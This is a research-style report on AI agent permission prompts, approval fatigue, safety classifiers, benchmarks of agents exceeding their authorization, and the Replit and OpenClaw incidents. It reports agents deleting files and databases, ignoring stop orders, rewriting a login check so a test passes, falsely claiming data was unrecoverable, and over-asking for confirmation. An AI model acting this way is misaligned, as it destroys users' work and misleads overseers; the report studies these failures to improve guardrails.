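Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

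### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company, which had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode's classifier also assessed these commands.

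The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published totals also show how far their decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is less than one percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions still got past it.

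Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, would produce this pattern. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

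These numbers warrant caution because Anthropic sells the product that did better and published the results itself. It describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to recognise. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and a developer responsible for a company's database may read requests more carefully than someone paid to complete tasks. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

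The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was answering. People who quickly click through requests reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may make up more of the later group. Anthropic doesn't report the size of each group or how it chose when the dangerous command appeared.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study. The classifier's earlier false-block rate of 0.4% suggests that it didn't outperform the testers simply by blocking everything. Its advantage may be smaller when the danger is less obvious, as with the vague requests in AmPermBench, because a user might know whose job or branch the agent is about to change. However, AmPermBench didn't compare auto mode with people.

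The study is therefore strong evidence that people can miss even obvious dangers among routine requests, but weaker evidence that developers working on their own projects catch only 13.6% of those dangers.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

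The approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful user from a careless one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Someone who rejects those 10 and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99%, and someone who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous, as they did in the tester study.

When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. A plan describes the intended approach in ordinary language, and the user makes one decision instead of dozens. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design or want to add a requirement, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they catch. A user who approves a sensible plan can still be surprised by the commands the agent uses to carry it out.

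### Flagged production sessions

Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

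Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% included a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 12 in each caused serious harm. If the system flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful sessions would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

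Saved rules may also allow many commands in manual-mode sessions without a prompt, so some of the harm in those sessions may come from users' rules rather than their answers to prompts.

### How settings drift away from the risk

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with a rule, so the share of all users with a rule that permitted almost any command was either about 48% or about 24%.

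The share of users with shell allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

Users tend to choose these settings based more on how annoying the prompts are than on how dangerous the action is. If an agent runs Python all day, a rule that allows Python without asking saves the user a lot of clicking, but it also removes the prompt before a script that could do serious damage.

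UpGuard found similar rules when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub.

| Command allowed with any arguments | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, or run any other command on them | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files permanently | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download scripts or send files to a server | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Publish code to a shared project | 19.7% |
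| `python` | Run any Python script | 14.5% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule. Developers normally keep these files out of shared projects, so those who published them may be less careful than average. Each file also covers only one project. UpGuard sells security services, so it has an interest in finding risks, but the settings are recorded in the files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the paper behind the YoloFS file system, found that problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those 105, the harness was approving actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could miss the danger.

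### Independent studies of approval fatigue

Two independent surveys support the claim that many developers approve actions without much attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

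Three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This supports the objection that the paid testers may have been less attentive than developers with something at stake. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired or in a hurry. A harness that turns such approvals into an allow-rule would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying attention.

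Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code (61%) and the others (67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the actions approved without close review, such as reading a password file, leave no trace in the code that the developer later reviews.

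Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the association remained. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands.

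Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their submissions, mainly because people finished too quickly. The surveys can show that inattentive approval is common, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

Yan (2026) measured this in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

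People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks were very different. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and the day had only 18 prompts, more than a third of them for unrequested actions, so people had less time to get used to clicking "allow". Some of the unrequested actions were easy to mistake for help. Most participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

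A second group received prompts only when a model had flagged the action. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Detecting a risky action is therefore not enough to stop it if the guardrail leaves the final decision to a person who tends to approve.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked unrequested actions without blocking any requested ones, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

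All three groups felt strongly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system works. Nobody in the simulation could lose real money or data, and the experiment was too short to measure fatigue. The experiment is still relevant beyond coding. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but its published safety data covers only Claude Code.

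### When is it worth asking?

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than the cost of the interruption. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and k the cost of asking. Then the harness should ask when

p × L × c > k

Suppose a shell command has a 0.1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $5. Asking a developer to approve it takes roughly 20 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $90 an hour. If the developer catches 17% of harmful commands, asking prevents an average loss of $0.85 and is worthwhile. At a catch rate of 5%, it prevents only $0.25 and costs more than it saves. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 10%.

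Whether asking a person to approve each action works depends on the stakes and on how much the reviewer can see. All the figures in this table are assumptions except the two catch rates from the tester study.

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss | Catch rate | Loss averted by asking | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command, early in the session | 0.1% | $5,000 | 17% | $0.85 | Yes |
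| Shell command, after 50 prompts | 0.1% | $5,000 | 5% | $0.25 | No |
| Change to a production database, after 50 prompts | 0.1% | $100,000 | 5% | $5.00 | Yes |
| $80 refund, with the order on screen | 5% | $80 | 50% | $2.00 | Yes |

The shop's rule that staff must approve refunds above $50 passes this test even though each refund is small, because mistakes are fairly common and staff can compare the request with the order. If staff saw only a customer number and an amount, they might catch 5% of the mistakes, and asking them would prevent just $0.20 of loss.

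When asking a person isn't worth the cost, a classifier can still check the action. If it catches 89% of harmful commands, it prevents $4.45 of the expected $5 loss, before subtracting the cost of running it and of its false blocks. Adding a human prompt after it would prevent only about $0.03 more, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. For a possible $100,000 loss, the prompt would prevent about $0.57, so it is just worthwhile. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

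The formula treats each question separately, but each one may make the reviewer less attentive to the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that asking more often can make a guardrail less safe. Its results come from simulated reviewers, not people, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous actions shown in the first 50 prompts and 5% of those shown later. If the user has to review all 200, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the user catches 8% of them. If a filter selects only the 50 riskiest actions for review, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the user catches 17% of that 90%, or about 15% of all dangerous actions. The user answers a quarter as many prompts and catches nearly twice as many dangerous actions. Selective review catches more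 than full review as long as the 50 prompts include more than 47% of the dangerous actions, so the filter doesn't have to be very accurate.

A company can also try to raise the catch rate. Prompts that show which files a command will delete give the reviewer something to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to evaluate the agent's work, and keeping the decision away from anyone who benefits from approval. In the shop, an employee whose bonus depends on closing customers' complaints quickly shouldn't be the one who approves refunds.

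## How often do agents exceed their instructions when nobody attacks them?

In tests designed to elicit unauthorized actions, agents take them in about one run in five. The rate in everyday work is much less certain. In 20,574 real coding sessions, developers objected to an agent going beyond its task about eight times per 100 sessions, but this count excludes any cases they didn't notice.

### Unauthorized actions and harmful actions

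*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user called Emily who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The emails it deleted were promotions, so Emily has lost nothing. But she had asked only for suggestions, and next time the agent might delete something she needs.

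An action can be unauthorized without being harmful, and harmful without being unauthorized. In the online shop, the four combinations might look like this:

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Refund the broken kettle | Refund an order that staff approved by mistake |
| Unauthorized | Close another customer's complaint, which was already settled | Cancel another customer's order |

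Most safety tests would miss what happened to Emily. Prompt-injection benchmarks test whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, and nobody planted any in her inbox. Benchmarks that measure damage would rate the run as safe, and those that measure task completion would count it as a success because she got her list. Most of the 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed set no verifiable limits for the agent. In July 2026, Rashidi found that only one of 39 papers measured unrequested actions on harmless tasks.

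### AuthorizationBench: 44 real cases, 286 tasks

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 reported cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's instruction, drawing on news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They wrote each case as an authorization contract, A = (I, C, O):

- I is the user's instruction, in ordinary language.
- C is a list of outcomes that count as completing the task.
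- O is a list of actions that the instruction did not authorize.

A run completes the task if it achieves at least one outcome in C, and it oversteps if it includes at least one action in O. A run can do both. In one task, a user asked the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, when the user had only allowed it to consult the forum.

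The researchers used language models to create 242 variations of these tasks, changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Most of the pressures are ordinary, such as a request that may leave its limits unclear, an expired instruction that may still seem to apply, or a permitted route that may take more steps than a shortcut. But in 118 of the 286 tasks, the pressure is an attack, either an injected command or a forged document that appears to grant permission.

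The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, and there is always a permitted way to finish the task. A language model plays the user. It replies only when the agent contacts it, and it refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

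| Runs | Share that overstepped |
|---|---|
| All 6,864 | 19.2% |
| Lowest configuration (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Highest configuration (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| 87 matched pairs: ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| 87 matched pairs: injection | 17.6% |
| 91 matched pairs: the forbidden action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| 91 matched pairs: it does no direct harm | 20.8% |
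| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |

The 23.5% figure better reflects how often agents overstep when nobody attacks them, because the overall 19.2% includes attacks. The researchers matched the tasks behind the 23.5% with similar ones containing an injection. With all four models and all three harnesses, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure than under injection. One plausible reason is that developers train models to reject planted instructions, but a vague request from the user contains nothing suspicious. Stronger attacks could still reverse this result.

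Agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action did direct harm as when it didn't. The rates differed by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Tasks without direct harm produced 481 of the 1,315 oversteps (36.6%). A test that counted only harm would have missed those 481.

Agents overstepped their instructions in 19.1% of the runs they completed, and completion and overstepping were not correlated across the 24 configurations. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks and overstepped more than any other model. Agents can also overstep without finishing the task. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

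More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Developers therefore can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will keep an agent within its limits.

A more capable model may be better at respecting limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by attacking systems the client had placed off limits, so the right response was to leave the task unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the limits 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, and its completion rate was also 10 points higher when there were no limits. Two models from one company can't establish a general trend.

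Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked whether each AuthorizationBench run contained a forbidden action, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs. In one disagreement, a performer had asked an AI agent to send the dates of past shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human reviewer thought it had shared too much, while Claude classified the extra details as useful context. Claude checked only for the actions listed in each contract, so the benchmark doesn't count oversteps that nobody foresaw.

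A single run can also make an agent look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times each in all 24 configurations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the 720 task-configuration pairs. This risk accumulates for a user who gives an agent the same job every week.

### Do agents that ask first overstep less?

In 31.8% of the AuthorizationBench runs, the agent contacted the simulated user before completing the task. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower (95% confidence interval, 25% to 52%) when the agent had contacted the user.

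This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign some agents to ask and others to stay silent. The limits of some tasks may be so obvious that agents both ask about them and respect them.

Many of the questions also came too late. Among the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent contacted the user at any point, 214 (68.4%) contained questions only after the first forbidden action. If the runs are regrouped by whether a question came before any overstep, the gap becomes much wider:

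- a question came first: 99 of 2,034 runs overstepped, or 4.9%
- no question came first: 1,216 of 4,830 runs overstepped, or 25.2%

But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps with its first action has had no chance to ask. Together, the two comparisons suggest that it matters when an agent asks, but only an experiment that makes agents ask could measure how much.

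The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas people in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the unrequested actions flagged for them. So asking real users would probably prevent fewer oversteps.

### OverEager-Bench: coding agents without approval prompts

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents handle ordinary requests. Its benchmark, OverEager-Bench, has 500 scenarios with traps, which are unauthorized actions that code can detect afterwards. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

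A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents also deleted the credentials, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. In another scenario, a user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass, and it rewrote the login-checking function to let everyone through.

The researchers also had to make sure that each scenario could distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. They wrote three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager, and recorded the set of traps that each triggered. They kept a scenario only if

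T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), and T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager).

A less cautious script could never trigger fewer traps than a more cautious one, and the overeager script had to trigger at least one trap that the cautious script avoided. Qu and colleagues then tested 15 combinations of four coding products and six models in about 7,500 runs. On average, the agents triggered a trap in 10.8% of runs.

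Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs. They confirmed 19 of the 25 that the code had flagged and found no oversteps that it had missed. The other six were false alarms, all from one type of scenario, where a rule could fire even though the run had left no files to inspect. If the sample is representative, about a quarter of the reported oversteps are doubtful.

### What happens when the prompt states the limits?

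Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, differing only in whether a section spelled out what the user had authorized. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped, limits stated | Overstepped, limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

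The researchers conclude that a benchmark that states the limits in its prompt mostly tests whether the agent can follow them. It doesn't test whether the agent can work out the limits itself, which is often necessary because users rarely list everything the agent must leave alone.

The same result suggests that users could take the simple precaution of stating limits in their requests, but the benefit may be much smaller than the table shows. In the full set of 500 scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of the runs with no stated limits and 11.8% of those with explicit ones, a difference of 2.6 points that could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues picked the smaller set of 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result from it as an upper bound. Results on the smaller set also varied widely when the experiment was repeated. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without stated limits was 21.1%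 in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another.

Agents can also exceed explicit limits. In one scenario that explicitly ruled some files out of scope, an agent running GLM-4.6 treated a folder as temporary leftovers and deleted it. The folder contained a database file needed for legal compliance and a note marked "do not delete".

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

The largest differences in OverEager-Bench were between harnesses. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, so its low rate doesn't simply reflect doing less work.

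Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a harness that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive. Approval prompts can't explain the gap, because the researchers had switched them off in OpenHands, as they had in Claude Code and Codex. The cause may be the harness's own instructions and tools, or a tendency for its agents to stop and write a question.

A later benchmark by some of the same researchers, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reversed the ranking. It tested four harnesses with five models, running each combination 500 times. The agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. OpenHands had the highest average, 36.16%, and the other three averaged between 11.20% and 16.08%.

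SNARE looks for situations in which agents overstep. Its 1,000 scenarios cover 24 kinds of overstep and five ways of expressing permission or refusal, from silence to an explicit ban, which makes 120 groups. For each combination of harness and model, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates how often each group produces an overstep, starting with no information.
2. It chooses the groups with the highest estimates, with some randomness so that it keeps trying uncertain ones. Each of the 24 kinds must receive at least 15 of the 500 runs.
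3. It adds one or two sources of pressure to each scenario, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes", a claim that the request came from a senior manager, or a bait file containing a password.
4. It runs the agent, updates the estimates and repeats.

The minimum uses 360 of the 500 runs, leaving 140 for the groups that have produced the most oversteps. Qu and colleagues therefore call 19.51% an elicitation rate, which measures how often SNARE can provoke an overstep. The rate's similarity to AuthorizationBench's 19.2% is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure, because the two benchmarks differ in how their tasks were chosen and which actions they count.

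SNARE also changed what counts as an overstep, which may explain much of the rise for OpenHands. The earlier benchmark checked for specific traps, while SNARE also counts any unexpected file the agent adds or removes, even if the user would have accepted the change. An agent could also read some of the pressure SNARE adds as permission, such as the phrase "feel free to clean up anything else".

The results suggest that the broader rule sometimes flags ordinary work. In 26 scenarios, at least 80% of the tested combinations of harness and model overstepped, and six of those scenarios explicitly gave permission. Some agents may have exceeded that permission, but such high rates could also mean that the rule counted files they were allowed to create.

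*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, shows the effect of the counting rule even more clearly. In the worst configurations, agents created unrequested test or draft scripts in 79% of runs on one group of tasks and changed unrelated files in 21.5% of runs on another. A single rate combining the two would be of little use for choosing a guardrail, because a leftover script may take seconds to delete while a changed file can break someone else's work.

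The harness had a larger effect than the model in both OverEager-Bench and SNARE. In SNARE, it accounted for 56% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for the model. Developers should therefore test the exact combination of harness and model they plan to use. Neither ranking justifies choosing or avoiding OpenHands.

### From test rates to ordinary use

The test rates apply to tasks that contain a temptation, and many everyday tasks don't. Suppose a share q of an agent's tasks contains such a temptation, the agent oversteps in a share r of those tasks, and it never oversteps in the rest. Its overall rate is then

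q × r

With r at 23.5%, AuthorizationBench's rate under ordinary pressure, the result depends almost entirely on q, which none of these benchmarks measures.

| Assumed share of tasks with a temptation | Tasks in which the agent oversteps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 11.8% |

The shop could estimate q from its own records. If its agent has only four tools and usually handles one order at a time, it will have little chance to overstep in most conversations. A coding agent with access to a developer's whole machine encounters unrelated files and stored passwords all the time, so its q is probably much higher.

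These rates also come from agents without guardrails, so they indicate how much a guardrail would have to catch. AuthorizationBench deliberately left forbidden actions possible, and OverEager-Bench ran without approval prompts. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations and 5% contain a temptation. Of those 50 conversations, the agent would overstep in about 12. A model judge that missed 17% of the oversteps, as auto mode's classifier did in Anthropic's test, would let about two through. The real number could be higher because, as AmPermBench showed, a judge may miss more of the oversteps that result from vague requests.

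### Complaints in 20,574 real coding sessions

The most useful field data come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, using logs that developers had made public. A language model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it did, and a second pass discarded its claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

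Each episode could fall into more than one category. The rates per 100 sessions below follow from the published shares.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Episodes per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a limit or instruction the developer had stated | 38.33% | 30 |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 21 |
| The agent went beyond the task on its own initiative | 10.20% | 8 |

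When agents went beyond the task, they often did so in one of two ways. Some took a question as permission to change the code, much as Emily's agent took a request for suggestions as permission to delete. Others responded to a small request by redesigning part of the project.

At eight episodes per 100 sessions, at most 8% of sessions contained a recorded complaint of this kind, because a single session can contain several episodes. But some broken instructions were also unauthorized actions, such as changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. Others involved too much caution, as when an agent kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop asking. The logs don't allow a precise total for unauthorized actions.

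These figures miss many oversteps because Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer mentioned to the agent. They couldn't count a deleted file that nobody missed or an unwanted change that the developer reversed without telling the agent. Developers who publish their logs may also differ from those who work on private company systems, and the study covers only coding.

Anthropic's review of flagged sessions can't fill this gap, because it doesn't show how common serious oversteps are among all sessions.

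Measures of success don't fill this gap either, because an agent that does what the user asked and then goes further could still receive a high rating. *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, reports that a language model gave 87.5% of its sessions a success rating of 50 or higher. Its researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that some agents had produced work entirely unrelated to the request.

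Serious damage was rare in the logs. In 90.5% of episodes, the problem wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but damaged nothing. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%, or about one for every 1,900 sessions) caused damage that was hard to reverse. That number is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time. Most of the 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for example by publishing a software release without confirmation or rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

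The low rate of damage may owe a lot to developers correcting the agents. Of the problems that the logs showed were solved, agents corrected only 3% without being told. Tang and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as people delegate longer tasks and watch less closely. People often use command-line agents for larger delegated jobs, and 7.8% of the damaging episodes with these agents affected outside systems, compared with 1.6% for agents built into a code editor.

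Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems per user message fell. The share of problems in which agents went beyond the task also fell, while the share in which they broke instructions rose. Newer models and changes in how people used agents may both have contributed. If the trend continues, users will have less unrequested work to undo, but they will still need a guardrail to enforce the limits they have stated.

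## Why did the guardrails fail in documented incidents?

Session logs record how often developers complain about an agent, but rarely what they had relied on to prevent the problem. The public record of five incidents from 2025 and 2026 is detailed enough to work this out. In four of them, people relied on a written instruction or a mistaken belief about how a system was set up, and no software blocked the harmful action.

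### Replit: a code freeze that no software enforced

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language descriptions. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* reports that the database contained 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

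Lemkin had ordered a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. By SaaStr's count, he warned it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the tools to edit code and run database commands. The app also used a single database for testing and live data, though Lemkin's team had assumed that the test version had its own.

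The agent's queries came back empty, and it then ran commands that erased the live records. Lemkin announced the loss on X on 18 July. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, so Lemkin isn't the only source for the deletion itself.

Either of two checks would have limited the damage. If the test and production databases had been separate, the agent could have destroyed only test data, even if it ignored the freeze. If the harness had enforced the freeze, any command that changed a file or a record would have failed. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, like telling the shop's agent "no refunds today" without switching off the refund tool.

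The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered because Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the function anyway and posted on 19 July that it had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation. Accounts differ on who restored the records. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

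The false answer about rollback is a good reason to distrust the agent's other statements, including its much-quoted apology. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model composes such a reply from the text of the conversation, as it does any other. The reply may correctly list the commands the agent ran, which can be checked against logs, but it isn't evidence of a motive or an emotion.

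Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and reports before he found the database gone, according to The Register's account, which gives dates, and he thought they were hiding bugs. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) instead describes the fabricated reports and user data as an attempt to hide the deletion. The false claim about rollback did come after the deletion.

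Within days, Replit announced that it would give each app separate development and production databases, improve rollback, and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the separation as a beta release, and Replit's later documentation describes the two kinds of database as running on different infrastructure. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. When a user leaves that mode to fix one file, the agent can change all the others too.

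Lemkin had returned to Replit by 19 July. The next day he complained that nobody could enforce a freeze in such a tool, and by his account the agent broke another freeze seconds later. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* quotes him as saying, "I will never trust Replit again." The Register reports that he kept working with Replit after the second broken freeze, but then concluded that it wasn't ready for non-technical users who want to build commercial software.

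### Summer Yue's inbox: an instruction lost from the conversation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent ran on her Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to her post, which Willison reproduces, she added "don't action until I tell you to". She gave this instruction once, whereas Lemkin repeated his many times, and she believes that it dropped out of the conversation.

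The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, and TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that it had done so for weeks. When Yue pointed the agent at her main inbox, it began deleting emails. Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued and added the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" to one of its commands. Yue ran to the computer and stopped it there.

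She blamed compaction. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that in this case the summary left out the requirement to wait for approval.

Some assumed numbers show why the test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes 500.

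| | Test inbox | Main inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100 | 5,000 |
| Tokens needed | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Share of the window | 25% | 1,250% |
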